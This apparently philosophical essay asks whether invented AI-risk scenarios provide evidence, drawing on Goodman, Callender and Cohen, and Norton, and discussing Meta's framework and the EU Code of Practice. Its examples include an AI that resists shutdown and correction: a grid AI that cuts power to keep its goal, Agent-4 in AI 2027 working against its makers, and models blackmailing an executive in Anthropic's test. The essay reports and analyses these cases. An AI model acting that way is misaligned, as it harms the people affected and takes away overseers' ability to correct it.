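# Whether stipulated scenarios give epistemic support in AI risk analysis

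## What a stipulated scenario is and how AI risk analysis uses it

Researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) often reason from scenarios in which they make up the AI systems, the companies and the events. They have a good reason to do this, because the systems that worry them most do not exist yet and nobody can examine them. But the practice raises the question of whether a made-up scenario can give evidence about AI. For example, an author might invent an AI system that runs a country's electricity grid and has a goal that its operators have misunderstood. Over several convincing pages, the author describes how the system cuts the power to a whole region to stop the operators from changing that goal, and thousands of people die. Readers finish the piece more worried about AI, but it is not obvious that they have learned anything about it.

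To *stipulate* something is to decide that it is so, without discovering it or arguing for it. The system's goal in the grid story, for example, is stipulated. A *scenario* is a description of a possible situation or course of events, some or all of whose features its author stipulates. An invented system can be placed in a real grid, with real backup plants and real rules about who may switch what off. The *target* of a scenario is the part of the world, present or future, that the scenario is meant to help readers understand better. The target of the grid story is the AI systems that utilities may one day install.

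A consideration gives a claim *epistemic support* when it makes the claim more reasonable to believe. In terms of probability, evidence E supports a claim H when P(H | E), the probability of H given E, is higher than P(H), the probability of H without it. A reader's worry is a poor measure of this support, because good prose can increase fear without making it any more reasonable to believe that grid systems will behave this way. There is also a specific reason to doubt that the story supports the claim, since its author could have written every word of it in a world where such systems are harmless. Nelson Goodman's theory of symbols, which holds that almost anything can stand for almost anything else, strengthens this objection.

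Risk analysts usually use the term *threat model* for an account of how a particular harm could come about, from cause to outcome. Dougherty and Pfau, in *Threat Models (AI)*, a wiki entry on a discussion site for AI safety researchers, define it as a story of how a risk plays out. They quote Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, who says a threat model ideally combines a development model and a risk model. The development model describes how we get artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do), and the risk model describes how AGI then leads to existential catastrophe.

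Shah's division helps identify what a scenario leaves out. The grid story has a risk model of a sort, since the author traces a path from the misunderstood goal to the blackout and the deaths. It has no development model. The author stipulates that the engineers failed to notice the goal and that a utility handed its switches to a system it could not overrule, but doesn't explain why either happened.

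Fields differ in how they use the term "threat modelling". *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) reserves it for harms that usually involve an adversary, such as a terrorist group, and treats threat modelling as one branch of risk modelling. AI safety researchers tend to use the term for accidents as well.

### Four uses of scenarios

The most famous scenario in the field is a thought experiment from a 2003 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He imagined a very intelligent machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which turns first the Earth and then ever larger parts of space into paperclip factories. Bostrom didn't need to say when this would happen or who would build the machine, because he wanted to distinguish great intelligence from sensible values, which people conflate, and a scenario with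 few details does that better than a detailed one.

A narrative forecast, by contrast, includes as much detail as it can. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published *AI 2027* in April 2025 with Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean. The story begins in mid-2025 and moves month by month from January 2027. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose successive AI systems take over more and more of its AI research. In October 2027 a leaked memo reveals that the newest system, Agent-4, may be working against its makers, and a committee has to decide whether to keep using it. The story then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, the committee keeps using Agent-4, and AI systems eventually wipe out humanity. In the "slowdown" ending, it votes to restrict Agent-4, the company builds systems it can understand better, and humanity survives, though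 a small group of people holds enormous power. *AI 2027* supports its story with separate research notes on topics such as computing power and timelines, and presents it as a forecast, which is a much bolder use of a story than Bostrom's.

The genre is older than *AI 2027*. The posts listed under LessWrong's wiki entry *Threat Models (AI)* include Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* from 2019 and Kokotajlo's 2021 post about a "Vignettes Workshop".

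AI developers' safety frameworks, which are their policies for handling catastrophic risks, include drier scenarios with no characters or plot. In one example from Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, an AI finds and exploits flaws in popular software that would take expert teams a month or more to find, and does so at far lower cost than anyone can manage without such an AI. Meta can test its models against this scenario.

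In a scenario-based test, researchers put a real model in a made-up situation and record what it does. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), researchers at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gave AI models access to the email of a fictional company. The messages revealed that an executive planned to shut the model down and that he was having an affair. The researchers stipulated the company, the plan and the affair, but not the model's response, which in many runs was blackmail. A test of this kind therefore produces at least one fact that the researchers did not stipulate, although that fact is about a model in a fictional office and the aim is to learn what models will do in real ones.

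### Threat scenarios in developers' frameworks

The question about the grid story matters in practice because companies and regulators rely on scenarios. Meta is the clearest case. It announced the current version of its framework in April 2026, and its *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) describes the new text as a more rigorous successor to the earlier Frontier AI Framework.

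Meta starts with a list of catastrophic outcomes in cybersecurity, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control over AI. For each outcome, its staff, with outside experts where appropriate, look for threat scenarios, which the company defines as potential causal pathways that may be sufficient to bring the outcome about. They then identify the capabilities and tendencies an AI would need to play its part in each pathway, and test for them. If a model could not substantially contribute to any of the scenarios, Meta rates it "moderate or lower" and may release it without safeguards specific to them. If deploying the model could substantially contribute to even one scenario, Meta rates it "high" and will deploy it only with safeguards that bring the risk back down. A "critical" rating also restricts further development.

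Whether a company's framework covers a risk can also depend on whether someone can write a scenario for it. One of Meta's four criteria for including an outcome is that it be "plausible", which means that someone can identify a causal pathway and define at least one scenario along it that testers can simulate. A danger without such a scenario stays off the main list, however serious it may be, though Meta names some outcomes for further research. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which assessed the frameworks of twelve companies, found similar reasoning at Cohere, a smaller developer. Cohere leaves out AI systems that copy themselves, partly because studies of that risk often lack clear threat models.

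Small details in a scenario, such as Meta's choice of victim, help determine which models need safeguards. In Meta's earlier framework, as Stelling and colleagues reproduce it, the first cyber scenario was a break-in to a fully patched corporate network with state-of-the-art defences. In the 2026 version, the victim has only the defences typical of an organisation of its class, and the break-in must result in large-scale casualties or significant financial loss. Other things being equal, a less capable model can break into a network with typical defences than into one with excellent defences, so the first change makes the scenario easier to fulfil, while the added condition about losses makes it harder. Meta may have good grounds for both changes.

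In its discussion of loss of control, Meta openly stipulates the final step. It focuses on the failure of two controls, the ability to evaluate an AI system before release and the ability to monitor it in use, and does not try to list the disasters that might result if people could no longer oversee the system. Meta assumes that catastrophic harm would eventually follow, because it thinks it unrealistic that such a system would always continue to perform as intended. Stating this assumption is candid and probably better than inventing a detailed disaster, but a sceptic would want an argument for this step.

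Outsiders can check only part of this, because Meta withholds the detailed steps of its scenarios while it works out how to balance transparency against security. Stelling and colleagues found concrete threat scenarios or causal pathways in only two of the twelve frameworks, Meta's and xAI's. xAI's framework describes in five steps how AI might help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. No company gave probability or severity scores for its risk models. These findings cover the 2025 versions, so they exclude Meta's rewrite and the policy Anthropic released in February 2026. Companies may also do more in private than they publish.

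A framework can rest on scenarios even if it doesn't publish any. Many developers set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they promise extra precautions. The Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, describes such thresholds in *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) as identifying the capabilities relevant to a threat scenario. Someone has to have a pathway to harm in mind before anyone can judge which capabilities are dangerous.

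### What the EU Code of Practice asks

Scenarios have a place in European Union regulation. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale risks that come with such capabilities. Providers can use the Code of Practice to show that they comply. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), the code is voluntary, and thirteen independent experts drew it up with input from more than a thousand stakeholders.

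Under the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), companies that sign commit to identifying a model's systemic risks and developing "appropriate" scenarios for each one, including an appropriate number and level of detail. They must then build on these scenarios to model the risk, which means specifying the pathways by which it might come about. Next they estimate the probability and severity of the harm, either as a number or with a label such as "moderate" or "critical". Finally, they decide whether the risk is acceptable and report to the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees these models. The report must include the modelling results and explain the uncertainties and assumptions about how people would use the model.

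The measure on scenarios is one sentence long, and its only standard is the word "appropriate", which the glossary explains as suitable and necessary for the purpose. The glossary defines a systemic risk scenario simply as a scenario in which a systemic risk might materialise. For experiments, by contrast, Samwald and colleagues define a standard of rigour that includes *external validity*, meaning that a result must be fit to serve as a proxy for behaviour outside the test. Evaluators can demonstrate this by, for example, documenting how the test environment differs from the real world. The definition of a scenario has no comparable requirement, so a signatory could satisfy its wording with a pathway as thin as the grid story and would have to rely on the later steps to reveal the weakness.

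This matters more than it did a year ago. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information later that month, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Stelling and colleagues note that California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and sets fines of up to $1 million for each time a developer violates its own framework.

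### Possible, likely, and preventable

People may use a scenario to support any of three claims: that an outcome is possible, that it is likely, or that a given measure would help. They often switch from one claim to another without noticing.

One path to an outcome is enough to show that the outcome is possible, provided that the path really leads there. Bostrom's machine supports a claim of this kind, that high intelligence can exist without humane goals. But some claims of possibility are stronger than others. The grid story may be free of contradiction and still depend on a control room that no utility would build, which would leave open whether the event could happen in any country we know. Meta's "plausible" requires more than freedom from contradiction, because testers must be able to simulate part of the pathway. It does not require any particular probability, although many readers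 will assume it does.

Claiming that the outcome is likely requires comparing it with all the other ways events could go, but a single scenario does not show how many there are or how probable each is. Engineers have long distinguished a scenario from its likelihood. Touzet and colleagues cite a 1981 definition by Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick that breaks risk into a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences. Under this definition, the likelihood has to be estimated separately. Touzet and colleagues add that estimates alone cannot give a comprehensive picture of the risk, and that scenarios without estimates cannot support real trade-offs.

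Judging whether a measure would help requires comparing what happens with it and what happens without it. Suppose an engineer reads the grid story and proposes a manual switch that cuts the AI off from the grid. If the switch is cheap, the proposal can be sensible even if the story is unlikely. But a real system of this sort must be unable to work around the switch, and a story can simply stipulate that. The two endings of *AI 2027* pose the same difficulty on a larger scale. *AI 2027* stipulates what follows the committee's vote in both branches, and slowing down works in the second because the writers judged that it would. The endings are therefore not a controlled comparison, even though their histories are identical up to the vote and one vote leads to survival.

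## The objection that stipulation makes representation too cheap

Suppose someone adds a one-sentence preface to the grid story, stating that its AI represents the systems utilities will install in the 2030s. Nobody could refute the preface by examining the story. It may also change how people read the story, because the imaginary machine now looks like a real one. Whether the preface adds any evidence depends on what it takes for one thing to represent another, which philosophers have mostly debated using pictures and scientific models as examples.

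### Goodman on pictures and labels

The philosopher Nelson Goodman begins *Languages of Art* (1968) with what he calls the most naive view of representation, that a picture represents an object if and only if it resembles the object.

Goodman argues that no degree of resemblance is sufficient to make one thing represent another. Everything resembles itself, but hardly anything represents itself. Resemblance also runs in both directions, so if a portrait looks like the Duke of Wellington, the Duke looks like the portrait, yet he does not represent it. Goodman adds that paintings resemble other paintings more than they resemble the things in them. Hilary Putnam later imagined an ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like Winston Churchill. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* (2016), Putnam denied that the ant had drawn Churchill, because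 it had never seen him and had no intention of depicting him.

Resemblance isn't necessary either. The name "Wellington" looks nothing like the Duke and still stands for him. *Theories of Pictorial Representation*, a set of lecture notes on Goodman's book, gives his conclusion as "almost anything may stand for almost anything else". A picture needs *denotation*, the relation by which a symbol stands for a thing. Goodman calls denotation "the core of representation" and treats pictures, like names and descriptions, as labels for their subjects. He also rejects a compromise in which a picture has to denote its subject and then represents it to the extent that it resembles it.

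This doesn't mean that a picture stands for whatever a viewer likes. For Goodman, a mark is a symbol only within a symbol system, whose rules connect symbols to what they stand for. English is one such system, and perspective drawing belongs to another. People have to learn to read even realistic pictures, which look realistic to them because they learned the rules so long ago that they no longer notice using them.

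An author might answer that the AI in the grid story represents future AI because the two are similar, so no stipulation is needed. Goodman thought similarity was just as easy to establish, since any two things are similar in some respect. The AI in the story resembles a real control system in that both run on computer chips, and a disgruntled employee in that both defy their managers. Calling two things similar is uninformative until someone specifies which respects matter, and an author can choose those as freely as the plot.

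Goodman raised a related problem about prediction in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1954). He defined "grue" to apply to things observed before a certain date and found to be green, and to things not observed by then that are blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the record fits both the prediction that emeralds examined after the date will be green and the prediction that they will be blue. Similarly, a model's record of following instructions in tests fits both the prediction that it will continue to follow them and the prediction that it will follow them only until it controls the grid. The assumption that the future will resemble the past cannot settle which prediction is right, because each describes a way in which it would. Goodman argued that people project "green" because it is better *entrenched*, meaning that they have long used it for predictions. A safety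 researcher would want a better reason than habit for preferring either prediction about the model.

### Pictures of unicorns and stories about AI

If representation requires denotation, pictures of things that don't exist are a problem. A picture of a unicorn can't denote a unicorn, because there are none. Goodman accepts this and says the picture has *null denotation*, meaning it stands for nothing. A picture of Pegasus also stands for nothing, but we can tell the two apart because they are different kinds of picture. Goodman calls the first a "unicorn-picture". The hyphenated phrase classifies the picture, as "landscape" or "still life" would, so a picture can be a unicorn-representation without being a representation *of* a unicorn, which would require a unicorn to exist.

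We can therefore always ask both what a picture stands for, if anything, and what kind of picture it is. The answers can differ even when the subject is real. For example, a cartoon that shows Churchill as a bulldog stands for Churchill but is a bulldog-picture.

This distinction is easy to miss in everyday English, including when people talk about AI scenarios. The phrase "a scenario about an AI that deceives its makers" may simply classify the scenario, or it may also imply that there is, or will be, a deceptive AI that the scenario describes. A thousand such scenarios would show that the kind is popular, but not whether any such AI will ever exist. Bostrom's paperclip machine can illustrate his point about intelligence and values without denoting anything. *AI 2027* is a forecast, so it has to be about events that will really happen or fail to happen, even though its company, OpenBrain,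 is fictional.

Future systems are an intermediate case between Churchill, who was real, and the unicorn, which is not. If utilities install AI to run grids in the 2030s, the label "AI that runs a grid" will apply to those systems, and if they never do, it will apply to nothing. Writing the preface does not help its author find out which will happen.

In his chapter on representation, Goodman uses the freedom of symbols as a premise against the resemblance theory and does not complain that mere stipulation makes representation too easy. He does worry about null denotation, which he addresses with the unicorn-picture. He also says little about where denotation comes from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Goodman's Aesthetics* (2005) notes that he studied the "routes" of reference, the ways in which symbols refer, and left aside its "roots", including why particular pictures denote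 what they do. Craig Callender and Jonathan Cohen traced those roots to stipulation and called the result "extremely cheap", but did not mean it as a complaint.

### Callender and Cohen's salt shaker

In *There Is No Special Problem About Scientific Representation*, Callender and Cohen (2006) wanted to end a dispute among philosophers of science about how models represent real things. Scientific models are full of falsehoods. One standard model of a rabbit population, for example, assumes infinitely many rabbits. Philosophers had therefore asked how such a model can be about real rabbits. Some had answered that it is similar to them, others that it shares their structure or that people can use it to draw inferences about them. Callender and Cohen think that models pose no puzzle that words and road signs don't also pose. People readily accept, for instance, that the word "cat" can represent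 cats without resembling them.

Callender and Cohen divide representations into fundamental and derivative ones. The idea comes from Paul Grice, who explained a speaker's meaning in terms of the speaker's intention to produce a belief in a listener. In Callender and Cohen's more general version, the fundamental representations are probably mental states, such as thoughts. Words, maps, equations and models are derivative, meaning they represent only because of their connection to something more fundamental. It is very hard to explain how a thought comes to be about Madagascar, and Callender and Cohen leave that to the philosophy of mind. It is then easy to explain how a model does, because someone who can already think about Madagascar decides that the model will stand for it.

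One of their examples is the signal to Paul Revere during the American Revolution. Revere and a friend agreed that one lantern in a Boston church tower would mean that the British were coming by land, and two that they were coming by sea. Two lanterns look nothing like an army in boats, but the agreement was enough to make them represent one, because the friend could count on Revere to see the lanterns and form the right belief.

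A salt shaker on a dinner table can represent Madagascar if someone at the table stipulates that it does. If another guest who knows about the stipulation asks this person to name a favourite land mass, the person can answer by pointing at the shaker. A left hand can also represent the Platonic form of beauty by stipulation. Philosophers still have to explain how mental states represent, which Callender and Cohen call the "hefty one-time fee", but after that every further representation needs little more than a stipulation.

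They apply this to science without qualification. A drawing represents a bridge because its maker stipulates that it does, and scientific representation is plausibly just the representation that scientists do. Other philosophers had resisted this idea. Daniela Bailer-Jones, for example, objected that if people can simply decide what represents what, a model might not be informative about the world.

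Callender and Cohen reply that such objections probably confuse two questions: what makes something a representation of its target (the *constitution question*) and what makes it a good one (the *normative question*). If Revere's friend had hung one lantern while the British came by sea, the signal would have been false and useless as a warning, but it would still have represented an attack by land. Likewise, a model of phlogiston, the substance chemists once believed burning things gave off, is as much a model as a model of electrons is. It is a worse model by the standards scientific realists use, such as success in prediction and explanation.

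Callender and Cohen reject similarity as an answer to the constitution question, but it can help to answer the normative one. An upturned right hand has roughly the shape of Michigan, so a speaker can point to a spot on it and a listener can infer where a town lies. A left hand could represent Michigan too, but it would be a poor choice. Callender and Cohen call such advantages "pragmatic", but they say in a footnote that pragmatic constraints can have epistemic force, because scientists choose their models partly to acquire knowledge.

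On this view, the preface to the grid story is enough to make the story's AI represent the utilities' future systems, but readers still have no reason to think that those systems will behave like that AI.

### Objections to bare stipulation

Callender and Cohen hold that a model represents a target if and only if a user of the model stipulates that it does, a view that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on scientific representation calls "Stipulative Fiat". Some critics doubt that stipulation achieves even this much. They call this the Humpty Dumpty problem, after the Lewis Carroll character who says "glory" and insists that he means "a nice knockdown argument". Philosophers of language were already debating in 1968 whether a speaker can do this, and according to the encyclopedia, Humpty Dumpty apparently can't. If he can't, perhaps a scientist can't make any model represent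 any target by a private decision either. The problem is less serious for AI scenarios because their authors usually state what the scenarios are about.

A more damaging objection concerns *surrogative reasoning*, which means studying a representation to draw conclusions about its target. A doctor studies an X-ray and learns about the patient's bones. But nobody can learn about Madagascar by studying the salt shaker, and the stipulation doesn't explain why the X-ray is different. A defender could add more rules. If the pepper mill stands for Mozambique and the shaker is to the right of it, a guest might infer that Madagascar lies east of Mozambique, which is true. But the guest is now reading the table as a map and trusting that someone put the objects in the right places, and neither follows from the decision that the shaker stands for Madagascar. Callender and Cohen can reply that usefulness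 for inference belongs to the normative question, but as the encyclopedia reasonably notes, someone still has to explain that usefulness.

Chuang Liu pressed this objection in 2015 by distinguishing symbolic representations, such as stop signs and airline logos, from epistemic ones, such as maps and scientific models (reported in Ruyant 2021, *True Griceanism*). An airline's logo brings the airline to mind, but nobody can learn from it where the airline flies. The salt shaker is likewise a *label*, meaning a representation that only picks out its target and lets us draw no new conclusions about it. (Goodman uses the word more broadly, for anything that denotes.) For Liu, the ability to inform people about a target is part of what makes something an epistemic representation, so Callender and Cohen cannot set it aside as a matter of usefulness.

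Adam Toon suggested a repair to Callender and Cohen's account in 2010. Their general idea, that models get their power to represent from mental states, doesn't require the connection to be a single act of stipulation. It could be more elaborate, and Toon's own proposal compares the use of models to make-believe.

Ruyant works out such a connection with an invented history of a city map. X wants Y to turn left, so X holds up a "turn left" sign. For a longer journey, X holds up a sign at every intersection, and later writes the whole sequence on a sheet of paper. X then keeps a collection of sheets, one for each pair of starting point and destination. Many of the sheets overlap. For example, the routes from the post office to the station and to the library both pass the city hall. So X merges the sheets into one drawing, with points for the intersections and lines between them, and hangs it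 in a public place with instructions for reading it. The original sign only gave Y an intention to turn left, whereas Y can use the map to find a route between any two marked places without asking X.

Ruyant draws several conditions from this story. People who use something as an epistemic representation need rules for interpreting it and a range of purposes for using it. They must also assume, or at least pretend, that following the rules reliably achieves those purposes. Since pretending is enough, a map can be inaccurate and still be an epistemic representation. Similarly, a government official who plans policy with *AI 2027*, and assumes that it is reliable for that purpose, may be using it as an epistemic representation in Ruyant's sense even if every prediction in it is wrong. Ruyant's account improves on the salt shaker example because it explains how people draw conclusions from a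 representation, but it doesn't guarantee that the conclusions are true.

Ruyant also distinguishes what a person uses a map to represent from what the map generally represents. A tourist who tries to find the way around New York with a map of Mexico City is using it to represent New York, but it is still a map of Mexico City, because the people who make and use maps consider representing Mexico City its proper use. Ruyant adapts this distinction from Grice, who separated what a speaker means on one occasion from what a word means in a language. He uses it to answer Brandon Boesch, who objected to Callender and Cohen in 2017 that one scientist's stipulation is not enough, because a scientific community has to "license" a model to represent a target. Such a licence has value to the extent that it depends on success, and communities tend to accept maps that get people where they want to go.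 A scenario about advanced AI can become just as well established without a record of success. Safety researchers have discussed Bostrom's machine since 2003, so everyone in the field knows what it stands for, but nobody can yet compare it with a machine of the kind he imagined.

### The objection as an argument about AI

The objection to AI scenarios is easier to test as a numbered argument. Let H be a claim about future AI, such as that AI systems running power grids will resist correction by their operators.

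1. A scenario represents future AI because its author stipulates that it does, and nothing more is needed.
2. The author is equally likely to make this stipulation whether H is true or false.
3. A fact supports H only if it is more probable when H is true than when H is false.
4. Therefore, the fact that the scenario represents future AI does not support H.
5. A scenario can support H only through the fact that it represents future AI.
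6. Therefore, no scenario supports H.

Critics of Callender and Cohen would reject the first premise, but rejecting it does not help someone who wants to use the scenario as evidence. If stipulation fails to connect the scenario to future AI, the scenario may represent nothing. Callender and Cohen themselves allow that when a target does not exist, people may only believe they are representing it. Ruyant's stricter conditions don't make representation much harder to achieve, since a reader can pretend that a scenario is reliable as easily as an author can stipulate what it stands for.

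The third premise follows from the definition of epistemic support. The *likelihood ratio* makes this precise. It is the probability of the evidence if H is true, divided by the probability of the evidence if H is false. A reader updates on the evidence by multiplying the odds of H by this ratio. Suppose a reader gives H a probability of 10%, which is odds of 1 to 9. If the author is equally likely to stipulate that the scenario represents future AI whether or not H is true, the ratio is 1 and the odds remain 1 to 9.

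The second premise has to be that the author is *equally likely* to make the stipulation whether or not AI is harmless. It isn't enough that the author *could* have written the same story in a world where AI is harmless. A smoke alarm can go off when there is no fire, but its sound is still evidence of fire because alarms go off more often when there is one. Equal likelihood is plausible for the stipulation by itself, because deciding what a fictional system stands for requires no contact with any real grid.

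A whole story by a well-informed author may be more likely to appear if H is true than if H is false. Suppose an engineer has worked on grid software for years and writes stories mainly when something at work alarms her. If there is a 60% chance that she would publish the grid story if H were true, and a 20% chance if H were false, the likelihood ratio is 3. Her publishing it should then raise the reader's odds on H from 1 to 9 (a probability of 10%) to 3 to 9 (25%). But this support comes from what the engineer knows, and she could have provided it by stating her opinion in one line. Her decision that the fictional AI stands for real ones adds nothing to it, so the statement "this scenario represents future AI" still supports nothing by itself.

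The argument fails at the fifth premise, which assumes that a scenario offers nothing beyond the fact that it represents something. Callender and Cohen's two questions show the mistake. Deciding that a hand will stand for Michigan doesn't tell anyone where Detroit is, but the shape of the hand can help. If the premise were true of scenarios, it would presumably also be true of engineering drawings and scientific models, which on their account also represent their targets by stipulation. But an accurate drawing of a bridge is good evidence about the bridge because the person who made it took measurements, even though someone had to decide which bridge it represented.

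A scenario might likewise offer more than its author's stipulations. There might be evidence for its starting assumptions, or good reasons to apply its conclusions to the world, as several positive accounts of surrogative reasoning require. Or part of the outcome might come from a real AI model, as it did in Anthropic's blackmail experiment. The objection doesn't rule out any of these possibilities, so it doesn't show that scenarios can never support claims about AI.

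The objection puts the burden of proof on the author, and Goodman's point about similarity makes that burden harder to meet. The grid story's author might say that the fictional AI is realistic because its makers trained it in the same way as today's models. That similarity matters only if there is reason to think this kind of training produces systems that resist correction. If there is such a reason, it supports the claim even without the story.

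## The view that a scenario supports only what its premises support

If the reasons behind a scenario would support its conclusion without the story, a sceptic can ask what the story adds. The philosopher of science John Norton thinks that thought experiments, which scientists carry out in their heads, are ordinary arguments in picturesque form and can justify nothing that the bare arguments could not. If the same is true of AI scenarios, the grid story supports its conclusion exactly as far as its premises and inferences do.

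### Norton's case

Thought experiments are puzzling because physicists seem to learn about nature from them without observing anything. Norton's 2004 chapter *Why Thought Experiments do not Transcend Empiricism* defends empiricism, the view that we can learn about the world only through experience. He argues that pure thought cannot create knowledge of the world and can only transform what we already know. A trustworthy transformation must lead from true premises to conclusions that are true or probably true, and the only way Norton knows to do this is by deductive or inductive argument.

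Norton's view fits Galileo's thought experiment about falling bodies well. Aristotle held that heavy bodies fall faster than light ones. Galileo imagined tying a light ball to a heavy one. If Aristotle was right, the light ball should slow the heavy one, so the pair should fall more slowly than the heavy ball alone. But the pair also weighs more than the heavy ball, so it should fall faster. The pair can't do both, so Aristotle's rule must be wrong. Norton points out that a brick and a pebble would work just as well as two balls. Since changing such details doesn't change the result, he concludes that the details have no evidential value, although they may make the argument easier to accept.

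Norton also describes an imaginary machine in which an electric motor turns a generator that powers the motor. He pictures it in detail, including a shiny brass meter that shows surplus power. Such a machine would violate the conservation of energy, and the meter shows a surplus only because Norton decided it would. Likewise, if the operators in the grid story reach for a manual switch and find that the AI has disabled it, that is because the author chose that outcome.

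People can also construct thought experiments with opposite results. A helicopter rotor generates lift by pushing air downwards, and the lift equals the mass of air it moves each second multiplied by the speed of that air. If an engineer doubles the rotor's radius and halves its rotation rate, then on Norton's assumptions about the blades it moves twice as much air at half the speed, and the lift stays the same. Repeating this forever leads to an infinitely large rotor that doesn't turn but still lifts the helicopter. But if the engineer starts with a motionless rotor, which has no lift, and doubles its size forever, the result is the same infinite, motionless rotor without lift. Norton argues that the first argument has a false premise, because endless doubling doesn't lead to a physically possible machine.

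AI scenarios come in such pairs too. Another author could write an equally convincing story in which the operators notice the misunderstood goal in the first week and correct it. To decide between them, readers have to find the premise on which the stories differ and look for evidence about it, rather than compare how well they are written. That premise is probably whether operators can detect a wrong goal before the system controls anything important.

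Without its characters, the grid story is an argument with roughly four premises: a utility lets an AI control its switches, the AI has a goal its operators misunderstand, a system with such a goal will try to prevent its operators from changing that goal, and nobody can restore the power in time. The third premise worries safety researchers most, but the story offers no evidence for it and only describes a system that behaves that way.

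Scenarios can still give support under this view, because Norton allows informal and inductive arguments as well as strict proofs, and premises that people know only tacitly. For example, an experienced operator may correctly judge, without being able to explain why, that a control room would react too slowly. A scenario built on such knowledge can support its conclusion, as long as the knowledge is real.

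Some technology researchers have adopted Norton's view as a working method. In *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work*, Ajmani, Houtti and colleagues (2026) recommend thought experiments to people who study how humans use computers, and warn against confusing them with speculative fiction. In their account, someone conducting a thought experiment posits a situation and then only deduces what follows, whereas speculative methods invite people to build imaginary worlds. Bostrom's paperclip machine is close to a thought experiment in this sense. *AI 2027* contains a great deal of world-building, so readers have to extract its argument before they can assess it.

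### Brown and Richmond on what thought experiments can add

The philosopher James Robert Brown, Norton's opponent in the debate, argues in *Why Thought Experiments Transcend Empiricism* that Galileo's case gives us knowledge of nature that does not come from experience. Galileo used no new data when he moved from Aristotle's theory to his own. His conclusion is not a truth of logic either, since bodies might have fallen at speeds that depended on their colour, and tying two red things together doesn't make anything redder. Brown concludes that in a few such cases we grasp a law of nature directly, in something like the way some mathematicians think we perceive numbers.

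He also questions whether Norton's reconstructions prove as much as Norton thinks. Suppose someone showed that whenever we judge one person to be bigger than another, the bigger person has more molecules. This would not show that we judge size by counting molecules. Similarly, an argument that reaches the same result as a thought experiment need not be what convinced us.

Norton replies that we know a lot about when eyesight fails, for example in the dark or at a distance, but have no comparable way of knowing when we have misperceived a law of nature. Brown concedes that the burden of proof is on him, because most philosophers of science are empiricists. Even if he is right, his view does little to support the grid story, because he claims this insight for only a few thought experiments, and what a utility will install in the 2030s is not a law of nature.

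Michael Stuart argues in *Norton and the Logic of Thought Experiments* (2016) that, by Norton's own empiricist standards, a thought experiment's logical form never justifies it in any deep sense. The sceptic about AI scenarios can accept this, because good logical form alone cannot show how real grid systems will behave.

*What really lives in the swamp* (Richmond 2025) offers a more useful defence for AI scenarios, holding that even absurd thought experiments can be informative. Its main example is Swampman, an exact physical copy of the philosopher Donald Davidson that forms by chance when lightning strikes a swamp. Some philosophers have used Swampman to attack the theory that a creature's mental states represent things only because of its history of evolutionary or other selection. Swampman has no such history but seems to think about things just as Davidson does. Defenders of the theory,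 following Ruth Millikan, reply that a magical copy isn't a real example of a thinking creature, so scientists can learn nothing from it about what thinking requires.

Richmond accepts that reply but uses Swampman for a different purpose. He imagines sending Davidson to one neuroscience laboratory and a cleaned-up Swampman to another, without telling the scientists which is which. Both laboratories would presumably explain their subject's memory and navigation equally well, with the same methods. If so, those explanations don't depend on evolutionary history, whether or not Swampman is a real example of anything.

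Real experiments use the same reasoning. Frogs will snap at small moving objects that look very little like flies. Biologists accept this as evidence that frogs rely on size and movement and ignore most other features of their prey, even though the objects aren't real flies. But a researcher who removes a feature has to check that removing it didn't change how the subject does the task. In one study of depth perception that Richmond cites, volunteers still saw depth without the cues that come from using two eyes, but only because the researchers had accidentally given them other cues.

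An author could use the grid story in this way by removing features from its AI. Suppose the argument that the AI will resist correction works equally well when the AI has no consciousness, malice or wish to survive. Then the argument doesn't depend on those features, and a critic can't answer it by saying that machines can't hate people. This is useful to know even if nobody ever builds such a system. However, Richmond's method shows what an explanation depends on, and it works for Swampman because we already have successful explanations of how people remember and navigate. We have no comparable record of explaining advanced AI, so removing malice from the argument doesn't show that the rest of it is correct.

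Richmond thinks that some of the reasoning in a thought experiment might reduce to induction, as Norton would expect, but that it also seems to draw on practical know-how and narrative. If so, stories may help people reason, but an invented event still isn't an observation.

### The argument from likelihood

The sceptic can also argue in terms of probability. The decision to let a fictional AI stand for real ones has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the sceptic extends this to everything else in the story. Norton observes that supporters of almost every scientific theory, including some very false ones, have easily found thought experiments in its favour. If writers can also produce a convincing story about almost any danger, real or not, the existence of such a story is very weak evidence that the danger is real.

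Suppose a reader assigns a 10% probability to the claim that AI grid systems will resist correction, and there is a 95% chance that someone will write a convincing story about such resistance whether or not the claim is true. The likelihood ratio is again 1, so even a hundred such stories would leave the probability at 10%. If the chance of a story were 95% when the claim is true and 90% when it is false, one story would raise the probability only to about 10.5%.

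Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and best-known writers to warn that advanced AI could destroy humanity, made a related point about films and novels. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), he reports that more than half the time he introduces the subject of advanced AI, people first mention something like *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots. He tells them that he tries to avoid generalising from fictional evidence. *Generalization From Fictional Evidence*, a wiki entry by Nesov, Ravid and steven0461, defines the mistake as drawing conclusions about the real world from statements "invented and selected for the purpose of writing fiction".

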